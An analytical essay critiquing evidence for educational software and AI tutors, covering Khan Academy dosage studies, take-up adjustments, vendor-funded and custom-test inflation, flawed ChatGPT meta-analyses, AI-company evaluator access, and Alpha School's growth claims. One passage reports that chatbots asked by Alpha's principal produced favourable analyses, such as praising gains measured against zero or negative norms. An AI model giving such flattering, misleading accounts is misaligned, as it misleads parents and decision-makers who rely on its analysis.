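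The heaviest users are often unusual in other ways. In Washington, DC, the pupils who used another program, Zearn, the most were more likely to be white or Asian and to live in richer areas, although the Khan Academy study found no such pattern. The DreamBox study found that use depended more on teachers and schools than on pupils' preferences. Holt suggests the 5 percent might have done just as well with pencil and paper.

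Holt compares the other 95 percent to patients who don't take a prescribed drug, and doubts that the vendors are to blame. But when patients stop taking a drug because it makes them ill, that counts against the drug. Holt describes a program that treated explanatory videos as hints and deducted points from pupils who watched them. Few pupils watched one. If the deductions led some pupils to give up on the program, a study limited to recommended use would leave out pupils for whom the software worked badly.

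### Following the same teachers from year to year

A better method is to see what happens when the same teacher uses the software more in one year than in another. Eames, Brunskill and colleagues did this in *Computer-assisted learning in the real world* (2026), using three years of data on more than 200,000 American pupils whose districts had licensed Khan Academy.

Yamkovenko, one of the researchers, explains the method in *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms*. Because the data cover several years for each pupil and teacher, the analysis can remove any difference that stays the same over time, such as a pupil's general motivation or a teacher's usual skill. It also replaces each pupil's own minutes with the average for the rest of the class. Otherwise, a child who became keener on mathematics one year and practised more as a result could make the software look effective.

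The main remaining problem is that a teacher who changes how long her class uses the software may change other things too. Suppose a teacher goes on a training course, comes back with better lessons and also doubles the time her class spends on Khan Academy. The estimated effect of the software would then include the benefit of the better lessons.

Yamkovenko describes three checks for this. Teachers in the same school tended to change their use together, which suggests that school policy drove many of the changes. More mathematics practice was not associated with better reading scores, as it might have been if teachers had improved generally. The results were essentially the same when the researchers used average minutes for the whole school instead of the class.

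These checks make a general improvement in teaching an unlikely explanation. They do less to rule out a school-wide push on mathematics. A school might buy a better textbook, hire a mathematics coach and tell everyone to use Khan Academy in the same year. Use would rise across the school, and mathematics scores might rise without any change in reading, in which case the school would pass all three checks.

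A class that averaged 6.6 hours of practice a year, or about 11 minutes a week, gained 0.031 SD compared with no practice, or about 0.005 SD per hour. The gains rose roughly in proportion to the time spent. This surprised Emma Brunskill, one of the researchers, who says in Stanford University's *Even small amounts of online math practice can improve skills* (2026) that she had expected pupils to need some minimum amount of practice before they benefited.

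Extending the same line to the recommended 30 minutes a week gives a projected gain of 0.085 SD, about a third of the 0.26 SD that the 2022 study found among pupils who met that target. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because some of those pupils may have practised for far more than 30 minutes, and the studies cover different years. But one would expect a large drop if much of the earlier gap came from the kind of pupil who practises a lot.

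*Multiple Studies Show Khan Academy Drives Learning Gains*, Grimaldi's summary of the evidence for Khan Academy itself, reports that the new study found gains of 0.09 to 0.18 SD for an extra 30 minutes a week or an extra 60 skills a year. That is far more practice than the average class did. The number of skills mastered is also a doubtful measure of how much students used the software, since a class with better lessons will probably master more skills in the same time.

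Two of the five researchers, including Yamkovenko, work for Khan Academy, and Brunskill sits on its research advisory board. Stanford added this to its article in a later edit. The *Replication Package for "Computer-Assisted Learning in the Real World"* (2025) contains the computer code but not the data, which belong to Khan Academy and the test's publisher. Other researchers can inspect the method, but they need permission to use the data before they can rerun it.

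### Adjusting for pupils who don't take part

In a randomised trial, researchers can estimate the effect on users without comparing users with non-users. Suppose a school draws lots to give a program to 100 pupils and leaves another 100 as a control group. Sixty of the first group use it, and 10 control pupils get hold of it anyway. The first group finishes 3 points ahead on average.

That 3-point lead is the intention-to-treat effect. Assignment raised the number of users by only 50 in every 100 pupils (60 minus 10). If the whole lead came from those 50, they must have gained 6 points each on average:

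3 ÷ (0.60 − 0.10) = 6

The calculation keeps the benefit of random assignment because it starts from the difference between the two complete groups. But the 6 points apply only to pupils who use the program because the school assigned it to them. The 40 who ignored it might have gained more or less from using it. The method also assumes that assignment affects scores only through use of the program, so being assigned must not change the scores of pupils who would have behaved the same way in either group.

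The definition of "use" can greatly change the answer. *The Effects of In-School Virtual Tutoring on Student Reading Development* (Ready, McCormick and Shmoys, 2024) reports a trial of BookNook, an online platform on which human tutors give structured reading lessons, with 1,777 pupils in grades 1 to 4 at six Californian charter schools. The researchers randomly assigned 42 of 77 groups of pupils to half-hour sessions two or three times a week for about ten weeks, while the rest kept their usual reading support.

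Pupils in the chosen groups finished 0.05 SD ahead on average, whether or not they attended. Ready and colleagues also report an advantage of 0.26 SD for pupils who completed at least 20 sessions, the recommended minimum. This larger figure is the intention-to-treat effect divided by the share of pupils who reached 20 sessions:

| What counts as use | Share of assigned pupils | Calculation | Reported effect |
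|---|---|---|---|
| Being assigned | 100% | 0.052 ÷ 1 | 0.052 SD |
| 10 or more sessions | 65.6% | 0.052 ÷ 0.656 | 0.080 SD |
| 20 or more sessions | 20.4% | 0.052 ÷ 0.204 | 0.257 SD |

All three figures come from the same difference in test scores. The bottom one is correct only if the other four-fifths of the assigned pupils gained nothing, even though they completed about ten sessions each on average. If so, the middle figure would be wrong, because it includes a benefit for pupils who completed 10 to 19 sessions. A stricter definition would inflate the result further. If just 5% of pupils had completed 25 sessions, the same division would give them a gain of more than 1 SD.

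*Coarsening Bias* (Marshall, 2016) shows that turning a dose into a yes-or-no measure can greatly inflate this kind of estimate. Assignment gives some sessions to pupils who stay below the cut-off, and any benefit they get is counted in the estimate for pupils above it. A more cautious calculation divides the 0.052 SD by the average of 13 sessions, which gives 0.004 SD a session, or about 0.08 SD for 20 sessions. This assumes that every session helps equally, which is probably not quite right but is more plausible than assuming that the first 19 sessions have no effect and the 20th produces a large gain.

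The 0.26 estimate is also very imprecise, with a plausible range of about 0.02 to 0.50. It would be a poor forecast for a school that got every child to attend 20 sessions. Pupils who completed fewer than 10 sessions had started about 0.19 SD behind the others, and nearly half of the variation in attendance was between the supervised rooms used for the sessions. Ready and colleagues conclude that some staff did not expect enough participation, and they warn that the same dosage might not have produced the same results for everyone.

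Other researchers have dropped that warning. Gurung and colleagues cite the 0.26 as evidence that virtual tutoring can be as effective as tutoring in person if schools carry it out properly. They also describe the uneven attendance as variation in "AI tutor use", although BookNook's tutors were people. The What Works Clearinghouse's review of *The Effects of In-School Virtual Tutoring on Student Reading Development* (2026) gave the trial its highest rating for research quality, but that rating doesn't cover the 0.26, because the review lists results only for the full sample, where the effect was 0.05, and for pupils learning English.

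### When the staff do more than increase use

The adjustment for take-up is least reliable when an intervention adds people as well as software. Suppose a school assigns pupils both mathematics software and a mentor. Only 40% use the software, nobody in the control group does, and the assigned pupils finish 4 points ahead. Dividing 4 by 0.4 suggests that the software raised its users' scores by 10 points.

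But suppose the mentors also helped with homework, and this raised the scores of all assigned pupils by 2 points, including those who never logged in. Only the other 2 points came through the program, so its users gained 2 ÷ 0.4, or 5 points, from it. The usual calculation gives twice that figure because it includes the effect of the mentors' teaching.

A mentor who only motivates pupils can cause the same error. The assumption holds if the encouragement does nothing except get pupils to use the program. But if it also makes them listen in class or finish their homework, some of the gain does not come from the software.

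Dividing the effect of a bundle by the use of any one part can credit that part with the whole effect. In the Tennessee trial, Oreopoulos and Low show that this calculation would attribute a gain of 0.040 SD to one extra chat a week with the AI tutor. They find this hard to believe and think the figure more likely reflects the effect of practice divided by a very small number of chats.

Three studies of Khan Academy give very different gains per hour of practice:

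| Study | What else changed with the hours | Gain per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Eames and colleagues, United States | Anything else that teachers or schools changed in the same year | 0.005 SD |
| Oreopoulos and Low, Tennessee | The usual remedial work, which the software replaced | 0.007 SD |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues, Uttar Pradesh | Added staff, prizes and a choice of exercises to suit each class | 0.021 SD |

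The last figure is the trial's 0.44 SD divided by about 21 extra hours of practice per pupil. Oreopoulos and colleagues set out to improve the quality of practice as well as the amount, and pupils with a lab-in-charge mastered almost 50% more skills per hour. That could explain part of the difference, but it could hardly explain a gain per hour three to four times as large as in the other studies. The Indian pupils also took a different test and lived at school, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the rest was due to the staff.

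A ministry that ignored the staff's contribution could still make an expensive mistake. Using the Indian figure, it would expect 20 extra hours of practice to raise scores by 0.42 SD, while the estimate from ordinary American classrooms implies a gain of about 0.09 SD.

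## How far do vendor funding and custom-made tests inflate results?

Several choices in a study, such as reporting only on the heaviest users, can make a product look better than it is, and a company that pays for the study can influence most of them. The developer effect is the tendency of evaluations run or paid for by a product's maker to report larger effects. Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020) measured it in *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, using studies that What Works Clearinghouse reviewers had already screened for quality. Effects were on average 1.7 times as large in developers' studies as in independent studies of the same programme.

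According to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, the researchers' 2019 draft counted a study as a developer's if the product's inventors, distributors or their employees took part in it or commissioned someone else, such as a university team, to do it. By this definition, there were 73 developer studies and 96 independent ones, going back to 1984. Some reports did not disclose who had paid, so Rebecca Wolf often had to contact each study's researchers to find out.

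The draft and the published paper both report a 70% difference, but for different comparisons. In the draft, developers' studies had 70% larger effects than other studies across all programmes, and 80% larger effects for the 18 programmes with both kinds of study. In the published paper, developers' studies had 70% larger effects than other studies of the same programme.

Comparing studies of the same programme matters because companies might only pay for trials of products they have good reason to think will work. If so, developers' studies would report larger effects even if they were honest. The comparison largely removes this problem, and Wolf and colleagues also adjusted for other features of the studies and programmes. They conclude that the larger effects did not arise simply because developers' programmes were better. But two trials of the same programme can still differ in the version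 of the product, the pupils and how much help schools received.

### Missing trials and missing pupils

A company that commissions a study can keep disappointing results private, while governments and foundations usually expect a report whatever the outcome. Wolf told The Hechinger Report that developers were more likely to "brand a failed trial a 'pilot' and file it away".

For example, a vendor might run four sound trials and find effects of 0.00, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.20 SD, an average of 0.10. If it publishes only the best two, readers will see an average of 0.175. Nobody could detect the problem by checking the published trials' methods, because the methods are sound. The same can happen within a single trial if the report leaves out the tests on which pupils did badly.

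Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers bury results more often than independent researchers do, but independent researchers may bury them too. In *A Framework for Learning From Null Results*, Jacob thinks the Clearinghouse's collection is probably missing a substantial number of failures. If some of these come from independent studies, the independent average is also too high, and developers' results are inflated by more than the 1.7 ratio suggests.

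Leaving out pupils can also make a useless programme look effective. Timothy Shanahan, a reading specialist, told a 2019 conference about a study that dropped struggling pupils who hadn't finished the programme but kept the struggling pupils in the control group. For example, if each group has 80 pupils who average 100 points and 20 weak readers who average 80, both groups average 96. Dropping the weak readers from the programme group raises its average to 100. With a standard deviation of 20 points, a programme that taught nothing now appears to have an effect of 0.2 SD. Wolf found a developer's study that had excluded some pupils after they were randomly assigned to the programme group.

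### Who wrote the test?

Betsy Wolf and Erica Harbatkin examined how effects depend on the test, using 373 studies and 1,553 effect sizes from the Clearinghouse. According to EdCentral, they sorted the tests into four kinds: broad independent tests, which cover achievement in a whole subject; narrow independent tests, which cover specific parts of it; tests written by the programme's developer; and tests written by the researchers who ran the study.

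Effects were larger on tests made by developers and researchers than on independent ones. Gilbert and Soland (2026), in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, report that Wolf and Harbatkin could not explain this difference by study quality, the kinds of pupils or how well schools carried out the programmes. Wolf and Harbatkin's median effects were also larger on narrow tests (0.17 SD) than on broad ones (0.10 SD), according to Sims, Anders and colleagues in *Experimental education research*.

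Alan Cheung and Robert Slavin's earlier review of 645 studies, summarised in Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes*, found that effects were about twice as large on tests made by the experimenters as on other tests, and about twice as large in small trials as in large ones. Multiplying these ratios together with the developer effect would be wrong, because the same study may be small, vendor-funded and based on the vendor's own test.

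The problem is clearest when the test covers something that only one group has studied. If pupils using a program spend a month on probability while the control group does ordinary arithmetic, a probability test will show a large effect. This shows that the pupils learned some probability, but not that the program teaches it better than a teacher would. *Measures Inherent to Treatments in Program Effectiveness Reviews* (Slavin and Madden, 2009) compared tests of this kind with tests of material that both groups had covered. In the Clearinghouse's reading and mathematics reviews, tests of material only one group had studied produced much larger effects in every comparison. The Clearinghouse averaged the results from both kinds of test, while Slavin's own review site excluded tests that favored one group in this way.

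Another possible explanation is that a programme prepares pupils for particular questions. Gilbert and Soland looked for this by measuring effects on each question, using 54 outcomes from 32 randomised trials. Effects were larger on tests where the benefit varied more between questions, but allowing for this variation reduced the gap between researchers' tests and independent ones only from 0.14 to 0.12 SD. An earlier version of the analysis, with fewer trials, had reduced the gap from 0.24 to 0.15 SD, so the result depends a good deal on which trials are included. Gilbert and Soland also mention a trial in which removing one question cut the measured effect by 40%.

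A large effect size can also reflect very little learning. *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes* (Rossiter, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reviewed reading programmes in low- and middle-income countries. On tests that researchers had designed, one more correct answer could raise the effect size by anywhere from 0.08 to 0.80 SD. If nearly all the pupils in a control group score zero, their scores barely vary, so even a tiny gain produces a large effect size. A vendor that reports a gain of 0.5 SD should therefore also say how many more questions pupils got right. Only 23% of the papers in the review reported both figures.

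### Extra help from the vendor's staff

In its own trial, a vendor can train the teachers, phone schools where use is low and send someone out when the software breaks. Unlike missing trials or missing pupils, this help can raise the reported effect by getting pupils to learn more. The result may be accurate for the software and the vendor's staff together, but it is misleading if the vendor credits the software alone and sells it to schools that will not get the same help. An independent evaluator who checks the test scores may never notice the staff's contribution.

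Trials by the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that funds education research, give a rough idea of how much such help might raise results. Its "efficacy" trials test a programme in ideal conditions. Its "effectiveness" trials are usually larger, with more ordinary conditions and less developer oversight. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis (2019), in *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative*, found average effects of 0.05 SD in efficacy trials and 0.01 SD in effectiveness trials. The comparison is loose because the two kinds of trial tested different programmes and only 23 of the 140 effect sizes came from effectiveness trials.

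Teacher coaching shows a similar decline. Kraft, Blazar and Hogan (2018), in *The Effect of Teacher Coaching*, report that larger programmes tested in effectiveness trials had only a fraction of the effect of smaller ones tested in efficacy trials. As with tutoring, a growing programme may struggle to find enough good coaches.

### What do large independent trials usually find?

Lortie-Forgues and Inglis provide a baseline for judging a vendor's claim. They collected 141 randomised trials, covering 1.2 million pupils, commissioned by the Education Endowment Foundation and its American counterpart, the National Center for Education Evaluation. Both organisations choose programmes that seem promising, hire independent evaluators, avoid tests tailored too closely to the programme and publish every result.

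The average effect was 0.06 SD, enough to lift a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Giving more weight to the more precise trials lowers it to 0.04. Only 23% of the trials found an effect clearly above zero, and 3% found one clearly below it. The programmes ranged from free breakfasts to chess lessons, so the average doesn't predict the effect of any particular piece of software. But a company that announces 0.3 SD is claiming five times the average effect of programmes that experts had already judged promising.

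The trials were also imprecise. The plausible range for a typical result was about 0.30 SD wide, so a trial that found the average effect would be consistent with a true effect anywhere from −0.09 to 0.21 SD. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis judged 40% of the trials uninformative because their results fitted an effective programme about as well as a useless one. So a vendor is often right that one disappointing independent trial doesn't prove its product fails.

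By the same reasoning, one excellent trial doesn't prove that a product works, even if nobody involved had anything to sell. Jonathan Haslam, writing in *Schools Week*, describes a self-regulated learning programme that had an effect of 0.76 in its first Education Endowment Foundation trial, the largest effect the charity had ever seen. In a scaled-up trial, the effect was 0.11. Vendor funding probably doesn't explain the drop, since the charity paid for both trials. The first result was probably partly luck, as the best of dozens of imprecise results usually is, and the programme may also have been harder to run well in more schools.

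### Are independent trials unfair to good programmes?

Developers can reasonably reply that a custom-made test may simply measure what the programme taught, whereas a broad examination would barely reflect the gains from a short course like those in Bloom's experiments. Sims and colleagues recommend closely matched tests for trials meant to check a theory of learning. In one study they cite, students who were taught to explain mathematical proofs to themselves did 0.95 SD better on a comprehension test that the researchers had written. This supports the idea behind the training, but Sims and colleagues warn that it can't show whether the training is better than other ways of teaching proofs, or worth its cost.

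The data support this reply only in part. If custom-made tests gave larger effects just because they were narrower, the difference should disappear among tests of similar breadth. Gilbert and Soland cite a review of educational apps for young children that checked something close to this. It separated tests of limited skills, such as naming letters, from tests of open-ended ones, such as vocabulary, and still found larger effects on the researchers' own tests. In a HuffPost column, one of the people behind Evidence for ESSA, a website that rates school programmes, responds to a colleague who asked why it excludes such tests even when they are "reliable and valid". He says they greatly overstate effects. A test that measures fractions accurately, for example, can still be unfair to a control group that never studied them.

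The other reply is that independent trials may run a programme badly. After an independent evaluation of MiniLit, an Australian reading programme, its developers complained that pupils had received too little of it and that the teaching had not followed the design closely enough (Wheldall, Wheldall and colleagues, 2020, *Researching the efficacy of a reading intervention*). Such complaints can be fair. For example, a trial of Khan Academy in the Uttar Pradesh schools without a lab-in-charge would have shown almost nothing about the website, because pupils there hardly used it.

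Bad implementation doesn't generally explain small effects very well, though. The Education Endowment Foundation's efficacy trials took place in conditions meant to be ideal, and their average effect was still only 0.05 SD. Even these trials may have fallen short of the ideal, but many buyers will fall further short. A developer who blames implementation is more convincing if they stated before the trial how many sessions pupils need and what help schools must provide. If ordinary schools can't meet those conditions without the vendor's staff, the independent trial's result is a useful warning to them.

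### Why the average effects of chatbots look so large

Two 2025 reviews reported large effects of ChatGPT on learning. Deng and colleagues pooled 62 studies and found an average effect of 0.70 SD, while Wang and Fan pooled 51 and found 0.87 SD. Both averages are more than ten times the 0.06 SD from the large independent trials.

Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026), in *Color Me Confounded*, went back to the individual studies. They checked whether the pupils with ChatGPT and the control group had similar teaching methods, similar practice for the final test and the same time to learn:

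| | Deng and colleagues | Wang and Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons checked | 63 | 46 |
| Clearly matched in all three respects | 6 | 3 |
| Clearly unmatched in at least one | 20 | 17 |
| Too little information to tell | 37 | 26 |

When the teaching methods clearly differed, the difference nearly always favoured the ChatGPT group. For instance, one group might get feedback from the chatbot while the other got none. If the first group learned more, feedback from a teacher or an answer sheet might have helped just as much. Lawson and colleagues give an example of a well-matched study, in which one group learned through dialogue with ChatGPT and the other through dialogue with a teacher trained for the purpose.

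In seven comparisons in the first review and eight in the second, students in the ChatGPT group could also use it during the final test. In one of these studies, they translated a text with ChatGPT while the control group translated by hand. As the experiment in Turkey showed, better results with AI don't mean students have learned more.

In 27 of the comparisons from the first review, students with ChatGPT did clearly better on a direct measure of unaided learning, but only one of those 27 was clearly matched in all three respects. Very little of the favourable evidence is therefore demonstrably sound. Lawson and colleagues don't prove that ChatGPT has no benefit, since most of the comparisons are unclear and some of those may have been fair.

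The journal retracted Wang and Fan's paper in April 2026, nearly a year after publishing it. According to Government Technology, the notice cited "concerns regarding discrepancies in the meta-analysis" without giving details. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT* had already reported numerous mistakes in copying data from the original studies. Lawson and colleagues also found that one of the 51 pooled articles was a duplicate, one had no control group and another was itself a meta-analysis.

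All of these problems can arise without vendor funding, because academic researchers who are keen on a new technology can also give it a weak competitor or a favourable test. Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues (2025) conclude in *ChatGPT in education* that researchers can't yet confidently attribute the gains to ChatGPT, and that the published averages may be too low or too high.

Later reviews that check for missing studies give mixed results. In *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which covers programming, the average effect on learning stays between 0.06 and 0.21 SD when any single study is left out. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a continually updated review of mathematics studies, gives an average of 0.50 SD after adjusting for missing studies, with a plausible range from 0.00 to 0.72. Neither review found signs that many studies were missing. But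 these checks can't correct for a control group that had worse teaching, and averaging many studies with that flaw makes the estimate look more precise without removing the bias.

### Who can publish a critical report on an AI company?

Researchers can test a school program without much help from its vendor. But to examine an unreleased AI model or a company's internal safety measures, they need the company's permission, which lets the company set conditions on what they publish. Two AI companies described their conditions in autumn 2026.

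In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

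OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its findings independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays in publication.

These terms make it harder for either company to bury a bad result, but the powers the companies keep could still matter. For example, a redaction might remove the number of times staff had to correct a model, and a delay might hold back a warning until customers were already using the model. The agreed scope at OpenAI also resembles the choice of test in education, because evaluators who examine only part of a system can't say how the rest performs. At Anthropic, "independently evaluated" could mean a report by METR's six staff or one by an evaluator with weaker rights, so a reader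 needs to know which.

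## What do Alpha School's results show about its AI?

Alpha School advertises with its own pupils' test scores instead of running a trial. This network of US private schools has about 1,500 pupils on roughly 50 campuses and charges up to $75,000 a year, according to *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha’s two-hour AI school day* (Arshad, 2026). It promises that pupils will learn twice as much as their peers in two hours of academic work a day, using an app called TimeBack that it markets as an AI tutor. Workshops on skills such as public speaking fill the rest of the day.

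On its website, Alpha School puts its pupils' average growth at 2.6 times that of their peers, and the first reason it gives is "adaptive AI software". Some news coverage describes the school in similar terms, such as CBS News' *This teacherless school says AI can teach students in 2 hours*. But Alpha employs a lot of adults and pays them well.

### What comes with the software?

The most detailed description is Astral Codex Ten's *Your Review* (2025), an essay by an anonymous parent who moved three children to Texas in 2024 to attend Alpha's GT School for gifted pupils. It is one family's account of a school with about ten pupils. The parent liked the school, and the children had previously attended one that took only the top 3% on an IQ test. Other campuses may work differently, and some details have probably changed since.

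Instead of teachers, Alpha has "guides", who motivate pupils but don't plan lessons or mark homework. According to the review, there is about one guide for every five pupils. Guides' pay started at $60,000 a year and rose to $100,000, and head guides earned $150,000, while the average Austin teacher earned about $40,000. Five pupils paying the $40,000 fee brought in $200,000, so a guide's $100,000 salary took half of that.

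Pupils also had video calls with remote coaches, most of whom seemed to be in Brazil. The software booked a call when a pupil kept making mistakes, and pupils could book one themselves. One of the parent's daughters had a call more than once a week. Every pupil also had a call before the final test for each grade in a subject. *Alpha School eligible for Texas voucher money despite rejected charter bid* (Churchill, 2026) describes a model in which software teaches the lessons and staff provide motivation and emotional support. That description leaves out the coaches, who helped pupils with their schoolwork.

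GT School also paid pupils about a dollar a day in school currency for finishing their lessons, and up to two dollars with bonuses, but only if they got at least 80% of the questions right. One summer, Alpha paid pupils a real dollar per lesson. The review cites experiments by the economist Roland Fryer in which paying children $2 a book made them read 40% more, while paying for higher test scores had no effect. Alpha's currency resembles the payments that worked, because it rewards finished lessons.

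The parent saw the effect at home. In the months before term, the children practised on IXL, the program that supplied most of their later lessons, and "it was a fight every time". After starting at the school, they asked to do extra IXL lessons in the park to earn more currency. The exercises came from the same program both times, so they can't explain the change. The prizes may explain it, but the children had also gained classmates, guides and a platform that chose their lessons.

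That platform contained no generative AI when the parent described it. It picked lessons from other companies' products, brought old topics back at intervals and tracked each child's progress. Alpha introduced TimeBack later in 2025. In Krudy and Miller's *Can AI Teach a Day's Lessons in Two Hours?*, Alpha's chief learning scientist, Carl Hendrick, says the system now gathers hundreds of data points on each pupil, such as pauses and guesses. Co-founder MacKenzie Price says it uses AI for personalised lesson plans and assessments, "not chatbots". Results from before and after the change therefore come from different software.

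The two hours are also flexible. The parent's children worked from a little after nine until about noon, with breaks. Pupils who arrive behind can add a third hour, according to Future of Education's *Your $50,000 Private School Is Lying to You*, a newsletter that promotes the school. Arshad cites guides and parents who told *Wired* that pupils worked late into the night to meet their goals.

Finally, Alpha chooses whom to admit. Meyer's *Does Alpha School Work for Regular Kids?* lists conditions from its application pages and interviews. Applicants spend up to a day or more at the school, must function "within a typical range of ability and independence", and must not have been suspended or expelled elsewhere for their behaviour. Price also looks for children who are "coachable" and want to attend. An employee quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 388* says the school admits everyone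 who can pay. Even if that is true, the fee and the unusual model would attract a particular kind of family, so the selection effect could still be large.

### How two points become "9x"

Alpha measures learning with MAP Growth, a standardised test that adjusts its questions to each pupil. Millions of American pupils take it, so its publisher can estimate how much pupils usually gain from a given starting score. Alpha divides each pupil's gain by that figure:

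growth ratio = points gained ÷ median gain of pupils in the same grade with the same starting score

If the median gain for a third-grader is 7 points, a gain of 14 counts as 2x. But Piper (2026) points out in *Why parents love a school with bogus numbers* that older pupils gain far less on this test. For a ninth-grader who reads at the 90th percentile, the expected gain from autumn to spring is 0.23 points. A gain of 2 points would therefore count as almost 9x (2 ÷ 0.23), even though it is within the test's normal random variation.

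This ninth-grader needs to gain only 0.46 points to reach 2x. Half of all such pupils gain more than 0.23 points, so nearly half would probably reach 2x at any school.

The ratio of actual to expected gain is meaningless when the expected gain is zero or negative, as it sometimes is in Alpha School's *Alpha’s Mid-Year Report Card Is In. Here’s What the Data Actually Says*. The report presents the 2025–26 results as analysed by two chatbots, Gemini and Claude, at the principal's request. One analysis describes a gain of 10 points in eleventh-grade mathematics, against a norm of 2, as 5.0x. It also praises reading gains of 2 to 3 points in grades where the norm is zero or below.

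Averaging the ratios distorts the result further. Suppose one pupil gains exactly the 7 points expected from the norms, a ratio of 1, and the ninth-grader gains 2 points, a ratio of 8.7. The average of their ratios is about 4.9, but together they gained 9 points against an expected 7.23, a ratio of about 1.2.

An average can also be high when most pupils fall well short of it. Five pupils with ratios of 1, 1, 1.5, 1.5 and 8 average 2.6x, though only one of them more than doubled the expected gain. Piper reports that Peter Naimoli, an Alpha parent, alleges the school's 2.6x is this kind of average. A 5x figure for the GT School came from only five pupils.

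### A fairer calculation

Dividing the total gain by the total expected gain avoids the problem, because a pupil with a tiny expected gain then has little influence. Alpha School's *Student Growth Summary Report* (2025) makes this possible for the 2024–25 school year. It gives the average gain in each grade and the gain projected for a school with the same starting score. These are some of the mathematics results:

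| Grade | Pupils | Average gain (points) | Projected gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten | 14 | 32.0 | 14.7 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 23 | 33.3 | 16.3 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 17 | 16.5 | 11.8 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 18 | 12.4 | 9.1 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 20 | 12.1 | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| All, kindergarten to grade 8 | 148 | 19.6 | 11.6 | 1.7 |

The same calculation for reading gives about 1.5x. No grade came close to 2.6x in either subject. The advertised figure may include results from another year or from high-school pupils, since this report has no results for grades 9 and above.

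Growth of 1.5 to 1.7 times the norm is still a strong result. About 84% of these pupils met their individual growth projections in each subject, compared with about half of pupils nationally. Not all small schools do this well. The 74's *Microschool students keep pace academically on national test, new data shows* (2026) reports that in a group of very small schools, 47% of pupils exceeded expected growth in mathematics and a little over half did in reading.

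The norms adjust for a pupil's starting score, but not for having parents who pay $40,000 for a school and help with homework every evening. Libby Hills, who advises the British government on AI in education, raised a similar objection to Alpha's more recent figures, telling Krudy and Miller that the figures are self-reported, cover only part of a school year and adjust only for autumn scores. A comparison with other private schools would be fairer, and a rough one is possible with NWEA's *Achievement and Growth Tables for Private Schools*, which gives growth on the same test for several kinds of private school.

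Rewards can also affect scores on the test. Piper says Alpha offers pupils huge prizes and payouts for doing well on it. If pupils try equally hard in autumn and spring, the rewards raise both scores and leave the gain about the same. But new pupils may not care much about the autumn test, then work hard on the spring one because they know what they can win. Part of their measured growth would then come from increased effort. The report also covers only pupils who took both tests, so anyone who left during the year is left out.

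### What does 42% mean?

In October 2026 *The New York Times* published an analysis of Alpha's internal data. Arshad reports that only 42% of pupils met the school's goal of growing twice as fast in both mathematics and reading. On the private campuses, about half of pupils up to grade 8 missed the goal in mathematics and roughly one in five missed it in reading.

Riley (2026), in *The future of education isn’t here*, says these figures expose a false claim. They contradict any promise that a typical pupil will double the expected growth in both subjects. But they don't show what the average was, since a few very large ratios could lift it above 2 even if most pupils were below. Nobody has reported how many similar pupils at other schools would meet the same goal, so it's also unclear how good a result 42% is. It would be impressive if 15% of those pupils would meet the goal, but not if 35%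 would.

The results for weaker pupils matter more to a public school. About a fifth of Alpha's private pupils started the year at or below the national median in mathematics, and only 37% of them reached 2x by winter. In an ordinary district, about half of all pupils would start at that level. This suggests that Alpha's results would be smaller in schools with fewer high scorers. It doesn't show that the software suits weaker pupils badly, because even at 1.5x they would be catching up.

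### The same software with less of the school around it

Alpha has offered its software in settings with fewer staff or less selection, which comes closer to testing the AI:

| Setting | Human support | Who attends | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private campuses | One guide per five pupils, remote coaches, prizes | Families who apply and pay | 1.5x to 1.7x growth in 2024–25 |
| Home pilot | No guides or school prizes | Home-schooling families | About 1x growth |
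| Unbound Academy | One guide per 20 pupils, according to the 2025 review | Any eligible Arizona pupil in grades 4 to 8 | 10% proficient in mathematics |
| Public-school pilots | The schools' own staff, without Alpha's prizes | Ordinary public-school pupils | No scores published |

The home pilot used the same software for about two hours a day. In early data, its pupils progressed at about the normal rate (1x), according to the 2025 review, which attributes this to the lack of guides and incentives. That is the obvious explanation, but the families also differed, and the review doesn't include the number of children or how much their parents helped. The 1x figure is also the parent's report of unpublished figures, and it may have the same averaging problem as the 2.6x.

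Growing at the normal rate on two hours a day is a respectable result if the alternative is a full day of school. It is less impressive for home-schoolers if, as many of the review's readers thought, parents could easily teach the whole curriculum in that time. To show that the software helped, the pilot would have needed a comparison group of families using books for the same time. Piper reports that Alpha advertises "2x faster learning" for its current home product, Alpha Anywhere. That product may be better than the pilot version, but the campus results can't show this because they include the guides' effect.

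Unbound Academy, a free online school in Arizona, opened in autumn 2025 with Alpha's model and Price as president of its board. It is a charter school, which means that the state pays for it and an independent organisation runs it. 2 Hour Learning's *AI System Will Drive Academics at New Virtual Charter School* says it planned for up to 200 pupils in its first year. Meyer compares its first state test results with the targets in its charter application:

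| | Expected starting level | First-year target | Result | Arizona average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proficient in mathematics | 34% | 60% | 10% | 34% |
| Proficient in English | 40% | 65% | 28% | 42% |

Meyer concludes that making successful students is far harder than selecting them. When anyone could enrol, the model did fall short of its promoters' predictions. But the results can't show that selection explains the private campuses' success, because several other things changed as well.

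Unbound had about a quarter as many guides per pupil as Alpha, if the review's figure is right. It is also entirely online, and Jacobs's *Alpha reality check* notes that online schools have a poor academic record. Its pupils had no classmates in the room and no afternoon climbing wall to look forward to. They didn't use the AI alone either, since Unbound promises lessons guided by "real teachers and AI".

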